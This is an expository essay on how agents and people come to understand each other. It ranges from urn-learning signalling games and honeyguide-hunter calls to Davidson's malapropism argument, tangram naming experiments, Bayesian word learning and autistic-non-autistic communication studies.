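The proof also shows that such a code can fail completely with a new partner. Two pairs of machines that learn separately end up with opposite codes half the time. If their owner then swaps the sorters, the new pairs will score either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Their average score is no better than guessing, although every machine had an almost perfect record with its old partner.

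A high score also doesn't always show that the agents have a code. If 90 per cent of the tomatoes were soft, a sorter that sent everything to the shop would be right 90 per cent of the time. According to Argiento and colleagues, simulations suggest that learners sometimes settle into always taking the same action when one state is more common.

Learners can also get stuck with a code that only partly works. With three equally likely states, the sender might use one signal for two of them and alternate between the other two signals for the third. The receiver would then be right two-thirds of the time. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extends the analysis to any number of states and signals and shows that learning can end in arrangements like this one.

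### Whether two minds must have a meeting point

People usually adjust their meanings gradually rather than choose between two ready-made codes, and the things they talk about, such as the softness of a tomato, often vary by degrees. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, argue that two people with different concepts can still reach a point where neither needs to adjust further.

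They represent each person's mind as a space in which nearby points stand for similar things. When two people talk, each person's mental state changes in response to the other's, and a function maps their current pair of states to a new pair. A "meeting of minds" is a fixed point of this function, a pair of states that it leaves unchanged. For example, when a child points at something and an adult looks around for it, they reach a fixed point when the child sees that the adult is looking at the right place and the adult believes it is the right place.

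Warglien and Gärdenfors rely on L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem, proved in 1910, that every continuous function from a convex, compact set to itself has at least one fixed point. The reason is easy to see for a single quantity between 0 and 1. On a graph of the new value against the old one, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the new value equals the old one.

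A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The other two conditions demand more of the speakers:

- **Continuity** means that a small change in what one person conveys produces only a small change in the other's reaction. Suppose someone draws the line for "ripe" at a softness between 0 and 1. If she reacts to every value below 0.5 by moving to 1, and to every other value by moving to 0, no value stays the same. Words seem to break this condition, since a slight change of shade can turn "red" into "orange". Warglien and Gärdenfors reply that speakers can approximate a continuous function by using typical examples of each word, and finer distinctions where they need them.
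- **Convexity** means that everything between two points of the space also belongs to it. The circle of hues is not convex. If a listener always shifted a speaker's hue a quarter of the way round the circle, no hue would stay the same. Adding the greyer colours inside the circle makes the space convex, and the grey at the centre then stays where it is. But two people who can only agree about grey have not achieved much.

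Even when a fixed point exists, people may not find it. Suppose the gardener draws the line for "ripe" at 0.3 and the blind linguist draws it at 0.7. If each adopts the other's line at the same moment, they will keep swapping lines forever, even though any shared value would be a fixed point. If each instead moves a quarter of the way towards the other, the gap between them halves every time. Both ways of adjusting meet Brouwer's conditions, so those conditions don't determine whether two people will converge.

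Warglien and Gärdenfors add that a conversation converges if it keeps narrowing the possibilities. But their formal result guarantees only that the function maps some set of states onto itself. The set of all possible pairs of lines meets that condition even while the gardener and the linguist keep swapping.

People often manage to converge on a convention. Warglien and Gärdenfors describe an experiment by Bruno Galantucci in which players had to meet in one of several virtual rooms but could communicate only by drawing signs on an electronic pad. The players adjusted both their signs and their reactions until they met.

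However, a fixed point may hide a misunderstanding. In a 1960 court case, the parties to a contract had agreed on a delivery of "chicken" but disagreed about what the word meant. Warglien and Gärdenfors count it as a meeting of minds when both speakers believe they have understood, even though the speakers may mean different things. A meeting of minds can therefore fall short of mutual understanding.

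### A working code between people and birds

The greater honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax, shares a code with people. The bird knows where bees nest but needs help to open the nests. It chatters at people and flies from tree to tree until they reach a nest. They subdue the bees with smoke and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind. Honey hunters also call the birds. Yao hunters in northern Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm", which they learn from their fathers or other elders.

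Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether this call affects what the birds do. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, the researchers walked with hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, playing a recording of either the call, ordinary words or a dove every seven seconds. Compared with the other sounds, the call raised the probability of being guided by a honeyguide from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the probability of finding a nest this way from 17 to 54 per cent.

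Honeyguides might simply find the sound attractive. To test this, Spottiswoode and Wood played the same recordings in Mozambique and in northern Tanzania, where Hadza hunters call the birds with a melodic whistle (*Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, 2023). They made 77 searches of 15 minutes in Mozambique and 75 of 30 minutes in Tanzania. For comparison, they also played recordings of hunters shouting their own names. The table shows how often a honeyguide began to guide the researchers.

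| Recording | Tanzania | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Hunter shouting his name | 26.1% | 50% |

If honeyguides were born with a liking for these calls, both calls should have worked well in both places. Spottiswoode and Wood also measured how each sound faded between 3 and 30 metres and found that neither call carried especially well in its own region. They did not track learning in individual birds, but learning best explains the results.

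The hunters have good reason to keep to the local call. Hadza hunters find about 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide and 0.5 without one. Spottiswoode and Wood calculate that a hunter there who whistles, and so has an 81% chance of being guided by a honeyguide, can expect to find about 2.8 nests an hour, compared with 1.2 if he uses the Yao call.

They model hunter and bird as players in a game much like Lewis's, in which both do best if the bird responds to the hunter's call. Either call could become the local one, but the choice may not be entirely arbitrary. Hadza men also hunt animals on these trips, and say they whistle partly to "sound like birds". Yao hunters do not hunt mammals while looking for honey, and may benefit from a call that scares off elephants.

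### What the bird and the hunter know about each other

The hunter knows that the bird wants wax, that it is leading him somewhere, and that it usually goes silent when it arrives. The bird has evidently learned to associate a certain sound with people who open nests. It could have learned this the way the sorter learns about the lamps, without representing that the hunter wants honey or that he doesn't know where the nest is. Honeyguides may know more than that, but the playback experiments do not show it.

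Some honey-hunters talk to honeyguides as if the birds understood speech. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* reports that 26 of 74 hunters who used sounds to keep a bird's attention spoke or sang to it. One phrase was "show me the honey, I will harvest and save some for you". The bird may well respond to the voice, but we have no reason to think it understands the promise.

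The hunters may also misread the birds. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, recorded 108 guided hunts in Mozambique in 2018. On four of them, the honeyguide led people to another animal instead of bees: a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead galago (a small primate). Each time, the bird behaved much as it would at a bees' nest.

Yao hunters think the birds do this to warn them of danger, while some other peoples consider it a punishment for failing to share the wax. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues found no connection with earlier rewards, but they had only four cases. They think the birds most likely misremembered which place had bees.

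If they are right, the hunters have misunderstood the birds, but the cooperation continues anyway. The misunderstanding may even help, because all 21 Yao hunters the researchers asked said they leave wax for the birds partly so that the birds will keep warning them.

WUTC (2016) reports that Hadza hunters, by contrast, hide and burn honeycomb to keep honeyguides hungry so that they will guide again. The birds continue to guide people who withhold wax, but this does not show that they fail to notice the missing wax, since a hungry bird may have no better option.

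The hunter and the bird can largely rely on each other, as mutual understanding requires. But the hunter only partly understands the bird, and the bird may understand nothing about the hunter beyond what his call predicts.

### Codes that artificial agents build

Artificial agents can develop a code that works with many partners. In Luc Steels and Martin Loetzsch's "language games", agents meet in random pairs. The speaker refers to an object, inventing a word if necessary, and shows the listener the right object if the listener chooses wrongly. After enough games, the whole population shares a vocabulary. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (2025), which analyses such methods for groups of people and machines, notes that the agents never interpret a word in exactly the same way. Their interpretations only need to be similar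 enough for the task.

Any two members of such a population can talk without first working out a private code. But a newcomer from a different population would face the same problem as the swapped sorters, because populations that develop separately have no reason to choose the same words.

The 2025 framework also addresses the difficulties of including people among the agents, since people do not define their concepts formally and will not complete thousands of practice rounds. It therefore requires only enough understanding for a particular task, and uses success at the task as an indirect measure of that understanding. This measure can be misleading, as it is for the sorter that sends everything to the shop.

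*Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023) proposes a way to make success more informative. In its example, a doctoral student wants a database to find senior researchers but does not know how it organises its records. She gives it one researcher who fits and one who does not, and it returns a list of everyone who matches its current interpretation of her request. She receives a score for the list and chooses another pair of examples. The database never receives the score, so it must use her examples and cannot find the answer by trial and error alone.

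Kondylidis and colleagues tested this method with pairs of programs that organised their knowledge differently. The programs needed only a few examples to communicate well, but the examples that seemed most informative were also the most likely to mean different things to the two programs. An example that seems clear to a teacher may therefore be a poor choice for a student with a different cognitive architecture.

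### Testing for more than coordination

One way to test for understanding is to give the agents a new case in which the old response no longer serves the purpose. Suppose the farm starts to make chutney from firm tomatoes. The urn-based sorter has learned only to put tomatoes on the shelf when the white lamp is on. A sorter that knew the white lamp indicates firm tomatoes could send them to the kitchen as soon as someone told it what the kitchen needed. The lamps would be the same as before, so practice with the old code could not explain its success.

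Deliberate misuse of a signal tests whether the receiver can distinguish what the signal means from whether it is true. Suppose a sorter learns that the picking machine's new owner earns more when firm tomatoes go to the shop. If the sorter understands the owner's reasons, it should start to doubt the "soft" signal but keep trusting the "firm" one, because the owner gains nothing by calling soft tomatoes firm. It should do this before anyone has deceived it, whereas an agent that had learned only from rewards would have to lose points first.

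Researchers can also watch how an agent recovers from failure. Suppose the sorter has 1,000 "shop" balls and one "shelf" ball in its urn for the blue lamp, and then gets a partner that uses the opposite code. At first it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right about a blue lamp, and its failures don't change what is in the urn. A learner that forgets old successes would recover sooner, so fast recovery alone does not show understanding.

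The sorter's response to the white lamp is more revealing. If it realises from its mistakes with the blue lamp that its partner has reversed the code, it will also change its response to the white lamp, without first making mistakes there. The urn learner cannot do this, because it keeps a separate record for each lamp. A programmer could build in a rule for reversing two signals, so a fair test would use a larger code and faults the programmer had not foreseen.

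The honeyguides that led people to the wrong animals provide a little evidence about repair. The people led to the black mamba searched for bees for about ten minutes while the bird sat silently nearby, as it would have at a nest. The bird that led people to the python first took them to a real nest, which they decided not to open. It then started chattering again and led them on.

That second bird may have noticed that the hunters did not want the nest, but honeyguides often lead people to several nests in a row. Researchers could compare hunters who find a nest and reject it with hunters who walk past without seeing it. A bird that could tell the difference would lead the first group to another nest and call the second group back.

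## Revising interpretations in both directions

The urn-based sorter could keep misreading a new partner's lamps for thousands of tomatoes, whereas a person can often tell what a speaker means by a wrong word before the sentence is over. Davidson thought this ordinary skill shows how all communication works. He argued that a speaker and hearer have to end up with the same interpretation of an utterance, but don't have to share one beforehand.

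### Mrs Malaprop and her hearers

In Richard Brinsley Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson took the phrase as the title of a 1986 essay, now in the collection *The Essential Davidson*. Hearers have little trouble with such mistakes. They notice that the ordinary meaning would be absurd, and the similar sound leads them to the right word.

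Someone hearing Mrs Malaprop for the first time can understand that by "epitaph" she means *epithet*, though he never learned that meaning. This is a problem for the many philosophers and linguists who explain understanding by a system of meanings that speaker and hearer both learned in advance. Davidson describes such cases using a prior theory and a passing theory. Each is a description of how someone would interpret whatever the speaker might say, and the hearer need not be able to state it. The hearer's prior theory describes how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and his passing theory describes how he actually interprets her. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use.

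In Mrs Malaprop's case, the theories work as follows:

1. The hearer's prior theory takes "epitaph" to mean an inscription on a tomb.
2. Mrs Malaprop's prior theory is that he will take it to mean *epithet*. She is wrong about him, but she doesn't know it.
3. She speaks, intending him to take it to mean *epithet*. That is her passing theory.
4. He realises that she can't be talking about tombs, thinks of a similar word, and takes "epitaph" to mean *epithet*. That is his passing theory.

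He has understood her because their passing theories match, even though their prior theories differ. If their passing theories had differed, he would have misunderstood her even if they had agreed about every word beforehand. So only the passing theory must be shared, and it may be useless a minute later if she uses "epitaph" for something else.

The hearer has to do more than replace one word in one sentence. "Epitaph" takes over the whole role of "epithet", including its logical connections with other words, so if Mrs Malaprop added that her niece's epitaphs were all adjectives, he should be able to follow that too. For this reason Davidson calls even such a short-lived interpretation a theory.

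But speakers cannot mean whatever they like. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" to Alice and claims to mean "there's a nice knockdown argument for you". Davidson holds that Humpty Dumpty can't mean this, because he knows Alice has no way to interpret him that way. When a critic compared the philosopher Keith Donnellan's theory of meaning to Humpty Dumpty's, Donnellan replied that if he ended his answer with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him, because they now had the background. So a speaker has to keep track of what the hearer can understand, while the hearer adjusts to the speaker.

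Davidson thinks people do this all the time. With every new nickname, visitor or birth, people have to interpret a name they could not have learned in advance. He concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is a set of shared rules that people first learn and then apply. To understand each other, two people need to be able to converge on passing theories. He says there are no strict rules for doing this, and that people rely on "wit, luck, and wisdom".

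The example shows that a hearer can understand a speaker without knowing in advance what a particular word means, but not that he could do so if he knew none of the words. Mrs Malaprop's hearer understands "a nice" and "of" in the usual way, and he finds "epithet" among the words he already knows.

### Whether hearers still depend on convention

Ernie Lepore and the computer scientist Matthew Stone use a malapropism to defend convention. In their example, a guest admires a fancy bowl and calls it a "soup latrine". The hearer can tell from the setting that she means a vessel for soup, but "bowl", "urn" and "tureen" would all fit. He settles on "tureen" because it sounds like "latrine" and he knows what "tureen" conventionally means. Lepore and Stone conclude that the guest was trying to say "tureen" and slipped, so convention still determines what she meant.

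They treat new words in a similar way. They say that Dave Carnie only began to give "bromance" its meaning when he coined it in the 1990s, and that it took a community of speakers to settle what the word covers.

The hearer in the first example has to work out which word the guest was aiming for, but he also needs to know what *she* means by that word. If she had always called gravy boats "tureens", a friend who knew this would look for the gravy. Other people could argue about what "bromance" covered only if Carnie had already meant something by it. In *A Gricean theory of malaprops*, Unnsteinsson (2017) also treats malapropisms as slips, a special kind of mispronunciation, but holds that the speaker's intention determines what she says. So one can accept that the guest made a slip without accepting that convention fixes her meaning.

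*Temperate Semantic Conventionalism* accepts that conventions are generally not sufficient for communication, but denies that Davidson's thought experiment about radical interpretation shows they are unnecessary.

A different objection concerns people who cannot take part in the conversation. In Lazurca's *Overhearing uninterpreted sounds*, Jack and Jill are discussing a party that their friend John did not invite Jill to. Jack calls this "auspicious" and Jill calls it "ambitious", but both mean *suspicious*. Each knows what their own word means, so once they see that the two words match, each can work out what the other means. Jane, who is eavesdropping, can learn that the two words mean the same thing, but this doesn't tell her what either one means. Jack and Jill's questions to each other may not help her, because they ask about what puzzles them rather than what puzzles her. They have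 also chosen their words for each other, without considering what she would understand.

Jane could probably guess "suspicious" from the sound, as Mrs Malaprop's hearer does. But Lazurca uses near-English only to make the example readable. The argument is about a case in which the three share no words, and Lazurca concludes that Jane must then already know how either Jack or Jill speaks. Anyone who reads an old inscription, or a letter meant for someone else, is in her position. Scholars could use the Rosetta Stone to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs because it also carried the text in Greek, which they could read.

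This conclusion is too strong if Jane can see what Jack and Jill are talking about. A linguist who watches two villagers chase a rabbit has some evidence of what their words mean, even if he never speaks to them. He would learn much less from a conversation about a party that was over, and less still from an inscription whose makers had left no other trace. Davidson can maintain that a shared code is never necessary in principle, but people who can neither ask questions nor see what the speaker sees usually depend on one.

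### Naming pictures with a partner

In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied how people who can ask each other questions settle on a name for something. They gave both students in each pair the same twelve tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes, and put a screen between them. One student, the director, had to get the other to arrange the figures in a particular order. Each pair did this six times. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure the first time and 8 the last.

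The other partner could question the director's description, add to it or offer a better one, and the two moved on once both seemed satisfied. Michael Schober and Clark found in 1989 that overhearers, who could not do this, made more mistakes than the partner did, although they heard every word and spoke the same language. So a shared language does not fully replace taking part.

Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) called the result of such an exchange a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement between two people about how to think of an object. In their experiments, partners matched pictures of everyday things. If a set contained several shoes, they might call one of them "the loafer". In later sets it was the only shoe, but speakers often kept saying "the loafer" even though "the shoe" would have been enough. They were more likely to go back to "the shoe" with a new partner, which should not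 have made a difference if they were merely speaking out of habit.

But two people can agree on a name and still think of the object differently. One may see the ice skater's arms where the other sees a scarf. *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction* (Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversation changes concepts as well as labels. Participants rated the similarity of all 66 pairs of twelve tangrams. They then played a naming game with a partner for 24 rounds, with six figures in each round, and rated the pairs again. Their descriptions shrank much as in the older experiment, from about 440 words in the first round to about 40 in the last, according to the average fitted curve. The table shows the correlations between people's similarity ratings.

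| | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| People who played with someone else | 0.40 | 0.28 |

After the game, partners agreed with each other more than with other players, which the researchers take as evidence that conversation aligns concepts. But partners also agreed with each other less than they had before the game, so conversation may only have kept them from drifting as far apart as the others did. The study was exploratory and had fewer than twenty pairs.

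The researchers also measured how quickly people matched a spoken label to its tangram, using labels that each pair had chosen together. Partners' reaction times correlated at 0.28, compared with 0.10 for people from different pairs. For drawings of common objects, which nobody had discussed, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. This looks like better evidence of a change in concepts, but partners heard the same labels for the tangrams, while people from different pairs often heard different ones. The researchers corrected for label length and several kinds of ambiguity, but sharing a label might still explain part of the result.

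### A game without words

Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues (2014), in *Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning*, recorded people's brain activity while they tried to communicate without any existing code. *Conceptual Alignment* (Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, 2016) describes the game. Two players each move a shape on a digital board. Only one, the communicator, sees where both shapes should end up and which way they should point. He can plan for as long as he likes, but then has five seconds to show his partner what to do with her shape by moving his own. She then moves her shape, and both see a green tick or a red cross.

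Suppose her triangle should end up in the bottom right square, pointing left. He might move to that square, pause there to show it matters, wiggle to indicate the direction, and then go to his own position. In some pairs, the number of wiggles shows how many quarter-turns the triangle needs. In others, the communicator leaves the square in the direction the triangle should point. The same movement can mean different things to different pairs, and even to the same pair on different rounds.

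Both players revise their interpretations. The addressee has to work out what a movement means, though she may never have seen it before. When she gets it wrong, the communicator changes his next attempt based on the kind of mistake she made. So he seems to consider how she interpreted his movement, whereas the picking machine with urns would only have registered that it scored no point.

Stolk and colleagues call the result conceptual alignment, a state in which people's mental representations have become "aligned, or sufficiently compatible", although their experience and knowledge differ. They argue that if people were merely looking for an efficient code, pairs who started with the same knowledge and the same task should arrive at similar signals, but different pairs quickly develop different ones. This does not show that the players aligned their concepts, because two pairs of machines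 with urns can also start out identical and end up with opposite codes by chance. The speed of human players is better evidence, since people often understand a new signal the first time they see it, while artificial agents that learn by trial and error may need thousands of exchanges.

In the 2014 study, the researchers scanned both players' brains at once. Some of the problems were new to the pair, and for others they had already worked out signals in training. As the players settled on signals for the new problems, activity increased in part of the right temporal lobe in both their brains. Slow changes in this activity also matched between partners, but not between the communicator from one pair and the addressee from another, although both had done the same task.

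The matching changes were slower than the individual signals, which counts against the idea that each movement simply triggered the same response in both brains. The match appeared only when partners faced new problems and had to adjust to each other, not when they could rely on signals they had already established.

### Whether it takes the same kind of brain

Stolk, Verhagen and Toni conclude that when two people come to understand each other, their brains carry out the same computations in "the same neuronal substrate". If all mutual understanding required this, no person could reach it with an octopus, whose brain has no temporal lobe.

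The recordings do not support such a requirement, because players could use their established signals without the match between their brains. The match may help people reach an understanding, but they don't need it once they have one. Patients with damage to another region involved, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, can still produce effective signals, although they no longer fine-tune them to the interaction. The evidence is stronger for a third region, towards the back of the right temporal lobe. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, people became worse at using earlier events in the game to interpret a movement. This suggests that people need that region for the task, but a different kind of mind might do the same task with something else.

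Two brains can also be active in the same region without following the same procedure. A region can help both to produce signals and to interpret them while doing something different in each case. *A hierarchical model for interpersonal verbal communication*, a review of research on speech, finds it unclear whether mutual understanding has its own pattern of synchrony, apart from the synchrony that goes with processing speech together. *Having a chat and then watching a movie* reports that people who had talked with each other later responded more alike to a new film they had never discussed. So two people's brains can become more similar without the people having agreed on the meaning of anything in particular.

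Researchers can look for causes by changing brain activity instead of only recording it. *Shared intentionality modulates interpersonal neural synchronization at the establishment of communication system* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined a symbol game with brain recordings and weak electrical stimulation of both players. But even if such stimulation improved understanding between people, the result would show how human brains achieve it, but not what any two minds must have in common.

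The players in all these studies were human, whether they succeeded or failed, so the results can't show that mutual understanding requires brains of the same kind. To test that stronger claim, researchers would have to study pairs with different kinds of brain, or pairs in which one partner has no brain. Pairs of autistic and non-autistic people would not be enough, because they vary only within the human range. Stolk and colleagues recommend that designers give artificial agents an architecture that continuously updates the concepts shared with a partner. They do not seem to hold the stronger claim, since their recommendation would be pointless if only neurons could support mutual understanding.

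### From one partner to a community

If every conversation produced its own meanings, people would have to start again with each stranger. Robert Hawkins and colleagues have proposed a model that explains why they don't. In the model, a person keeps an estimate of how people in general use a word, and a separate estimate for each partner. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model. "Bayesian" means that the person updates her estimates by the rules of probability, and "hierarchical" means that she treats each partner's meanings as drawn from a range that the community's usage makes more or less likely. In symbols,

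P(m, c | d) ∝ P(d | m) × P(m | c) × P(c),

where m is what the partner means by the word, c is how the community uses it, and d is what the partner has said. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the gardener knows how five people use "ripe". Four mean "red", and one means "ready to eat". A new helper arrives and calls a soft green tomato "ripe". She thinks that someone who means "ready to eat" would say this 90 per cent of the time, and that someone who means "red" would say it by mistake 10 per cent of the time. She can then update her estimates as follows:

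1. Before the helper speaks, she expects him to be like the people she knows. The chance that he means "ready to eat" is 1/5, or 20 per cent.
2. She multiplies the chance of each meaning by how well it predicts his remark. This gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "ready to eat" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "red".
3. The chance that he means "ready to eat" is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent.
4. She also updates her view of the community. If he means "ready to eat", two of the six people she knows do. If he means "red", only one does. For the next stranger, the chance of "ready to eat" is therefore (0.69 × 2/6) + (0.31 × 1/6), or about 28 per cent.

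One remark has changed her interpretation of the helper a great deal but her expectations of strangers only slightly. If he says the same about another green tomato, the figure for him rises to 95 per cent. The figure for strangers rises only to 33 per cent, and repeating the remark can't raise it further, because he is only one person. If a second newcomer makes the second remark instead, the figure for strangers rises to 37 per cent.

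This fits how Brennan and Clark's speakers kept saying "the loafer" to an old partner but often dropped it with a new one. Hawkins and colleagues also had people play a picture-naming game with several partners in turn. Speakers went back to longer descriptions when they met a new partner, but less so as they met more partners, as if gradually learning what the whole group would understand.

The model makes part of Davidson's account precise. The gardener's estimate before the helper speaks corresponds to her prior theory, and the estimate she uses to interpret him corresponds to her passing theory. The model also gives a rule for getting from one to the other, which Davidson thought impossible. But the rule applies only to meanings that someone has already listed. The gardener considers only two possibilities, so if the helper used "ripe" to mean "sweet", she could never find out. A hearer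 of Mrs Malaprop has to think of "epithet" before he can judge how likely it is. Stolk, Verhagen and Toni likewise leave open how people search through so many possible interpretations so quickly.

### How reinterpretation differs from a fixed mapping

Reinterpretation often ends in a stable result. The students who agreed on "the ice skater" used the name as reliably as any code. A fixed mapping, for its part, may come from a long period of adjustment, as it does with the urns. So the two pictures of understanding do not differ over whether agents ever change or whether they converge. They differ in these respects:

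| | Fixed mapping | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which signal goes with which existing concept, and only while someone is setting up or correcting the mapping | How an agent reads a signal, or the concept behind it |
| Who changes | Whoever sets up the mapping, who may be an outsider such as a translator or an engineer | Either agent or both, in response to each other |
| How long the result holds | From one occasion to the next, until someone replaces the mapping | For one remark, one conversation or a whole acquaintance |
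| How the agents handle a new case | They apply the existing pairing, whether or not it suits the case | They treat a surprising use as a reason to reconsider what the other means |

The gardener in the Bayesian example changes her interpretation of "ripe" while following the same updating rule throughout. Because the rule is fixed, one could object that reinterpretation is just a more complicated fixed mapping, which pairs each utterance and everything before it with a meaning. But the two pictures disagree about whether the meaning paired with a word can change, and in her case it does. She could not have replaced the rule with a finished dictionary, because it would have needed entries for every possible history with every possible partner.

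The most important difference is whether a concept changes. Davidson distinguishes learning a new word for an old concept from learning a word for a concept one does not yet have, and calls the second "far deeper and more interesting". Mrs Malaprop's hearer only does the first. He already has the concept of an epithet, so a corrected mapping from her words to his existing concepts would describe his new interpretation. If he lacked that concept, no such mapping would be enough. There is strong evidence that ordinary conversation changes labels, but the tangram ratings are only weak evidence that it changes concepts.

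Two people who both revise at once may get no closer, as when the gardener and the blind linguist kept adopting each other's line for "ripe". Mrs Malaprop is easy to understand partly because she does not adjust at all, so only her hearer has to. When both sides revise, each has to notice what the other has changed. Stolk's players can do this because they take turns and see the result of each attempt.

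### The green tomato read both ways

The gardener can solve the green tomato problem with a fixed mapping from the machine's "ripe" to her word "soft". When the machine displays "ripe" for the green tomato, she reads "soft", agrees, and leaves the tomato on the plant because it isn't red. She has not changed what she means by "ripe", and nobody has changed the machine. The mapping will also work for a variety that stays firm when it is ready to eat. The machine won't display "ripe", and she will correctly conclude that the tomato isn't soft, but she will have learned nothing about which tomatoes to eat.

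With reinterpretation, she takes the display as a reason to doubt her own judgement. She tastes the green tomato, and it is good. Her concept of ripeness changes from being red to being ready to eat, and she now treats both redness and the display as signs of it. A week later, the machine displays "ripe" for a tomato that frost has softened, and it tastes terrible. This time she asks an engineer to add a sugar sensor. When a firm variety arrives, she and the engineer can again taste the fruit and decide whether to revise her judgement or the machine.

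Both solutions are correct but limited. The original machine responds only to pressure, so "soft" is the most accurate reading of its display. But no mapping onto the gardener's old concepts could have shown her that her idea of ripeness left out tomatoes worth eating. The understanding was one-sided because the machine could not revise anything without the engineer. The linguist can revise his own use of the word, so he and the gardener could reach a mutual understanding in which both use it to mean "ready to eat". They could also agree to say "red" and "soft" instead, which would end the confusion without changing either person's concepts.

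### When a fixed mapping is better

In 1977 the crew of a jumbo jet at Tenerife reported by radio that they were "at take-off". The controller took this to mean that the plane was waiting in position, but it was already moving down the runway, where it hit another jumbo jet, killing 583 people. Like the hearers Davidson describes, the controller had found a sensible interpretation of an odd phrase, but it was wrong, and he had no time to discover his mistake. Aviation authorities later reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off.

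Fixed mappings are also better when one side cannot ask for an explanation. A honeyguide cannot tell a hunter that it doesn't recognise his new whistle, so he does best to use the call that local birds already know. The same applies to someone writing for readers she will never meet. Partners who have developed their own names for things may understand each other efficiently, but anyone who takes over from one of them won't know what those names mean.

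People also need stable meanings to hold one another to what they say. If a tenant promises to pay by Friday and pays on Monday, he has broken his promise. A landlord who reinterpreted "Friday" each time to make the tenant's promise true would never discover this. Charitable interpretation helps a hearer understand someone who uses words in unfamiliar ways, but it also helps speakers who want to avoid blame.

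A fixed mapping covers only what its designers guessed people would need to say. Pilots and controllers use standard phrases for routine instructions, but when something happens that no phrase covers, they switch to plain language and ask each other questions.

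## Whether similar minds understand each other better

When a pilot and a controller switch to plain language, each has a fair idea of what might be worrying the other, partly because they have similar minds. Davidson thought two speakers had to be alike enough to group things in similar ways, and it seems natural that the more alike they are, the better they will understand each other. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly with autistic and non-autistic people.

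### How different autistic minds are

Autism is a lifelong condition that clinicians diagnose from difficulties with social communication, together with repetitive behaviour, narrow interests or unusual responses to sights and sounds. On average, autistic people process social information, such as facial expressions and hints, differently from non-autistic people.

But it may be an exaggeration to say that autistic people have a different cognitive architecture. An autistic and a non-autistic person usually have the same senses, and often the same first language, which makes them more alike in some ways than a blind person and a sighted one. As *Should We Continue to Tell Autistic People that Their Brains are Different?* notes, researchers traditionally identify autistic impairments by comparing the averages of two groups, and groups with different averages can still overlap. In *Autistic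 peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020), 72 adults completed a questionnaire about autistic traits, scored out of 50. The non-autistic participants scored between 3 and 28, and the autistic ones between 25 and 47.

### The double empathy problem

Suppose a non-autistic man asks an autistic colleague what she thought of his talk, and she says the second half was confusing. He thinks she is being rude. She meant to help, and when he goes quiet, she assumes he is working out how to improve the talk. According to *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), autistic people often speak this directly, and non-autistic people sometimes take it as rudeness, while other autistic people welcome it.

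The man and his colleague have misread each other equally, but psychologists have often explained such episodes by saying that autistic people have an impaired "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, calls this mutual misreading the double empathy problem and locates it in the interaction rather than in either person. *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012) defines it as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their outlooks diverge.

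Milton says that breakdowns in understanding between autistic and non-autistic people are unusual for non-autistic people but common for autistic people. He suggests that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than the reverse, because they have to live in it. In a 2026 lecture, reported in *Double Empathy On Stage* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026), he described research on misunderstandings within families, in which non-autistic relatives blamed the autistic person, while the autistic person considered both sides.

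If the trouble comes from a mismatch, it might disappear when both people are autistic. The two explanations then predict different results for three kinds of pair:

| | If autistic people have a deficit | If the problem is a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Both non-autistic | Best | Good |
| One of each | In between | Worst |
| Both autistic | Worst | Good |

### Passing on a story

In 2020, Crompton and colleagues tested these predictions with a version of the telephone game. A researcher read a story about a bear's surreal adventure to one person, who retold it to a second, and so on through a chain of eight. Three chains were made up of autistic people, three were made up of non-autistic people, and three mixed chains alternated between the two. The researchers counted how many of the story's 30 details each person passed on. The average was 13.0 in the autistic chains and 12.4 in the non-autistic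 ones, but only 8.9 in the mixed ones, as the mismatch account predicts.

Crompton and colleagues say that the mixed chains also lost details faster, but their regression suggests otherwise. In its fitted lines, the first person in a mixed chain passed on about 5.5 fewer details than the first person in a non-autistic chain, and by the eighth person the gap had shrunk to about 1.5. Much of the difference was therefore there from the start, when a non-autistic person who had just heard the story told it to an autistic one. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first speakers may have been anxious or have simplified the story for their listeners. Since there were only three of them, they may instead just have remembered less of it. When the researchers measured each score as a percentage of what the first person had passed on, the mixed chains still did worse, with 52 per cent against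 59 and 64 per cent for the other two kinds of chain.

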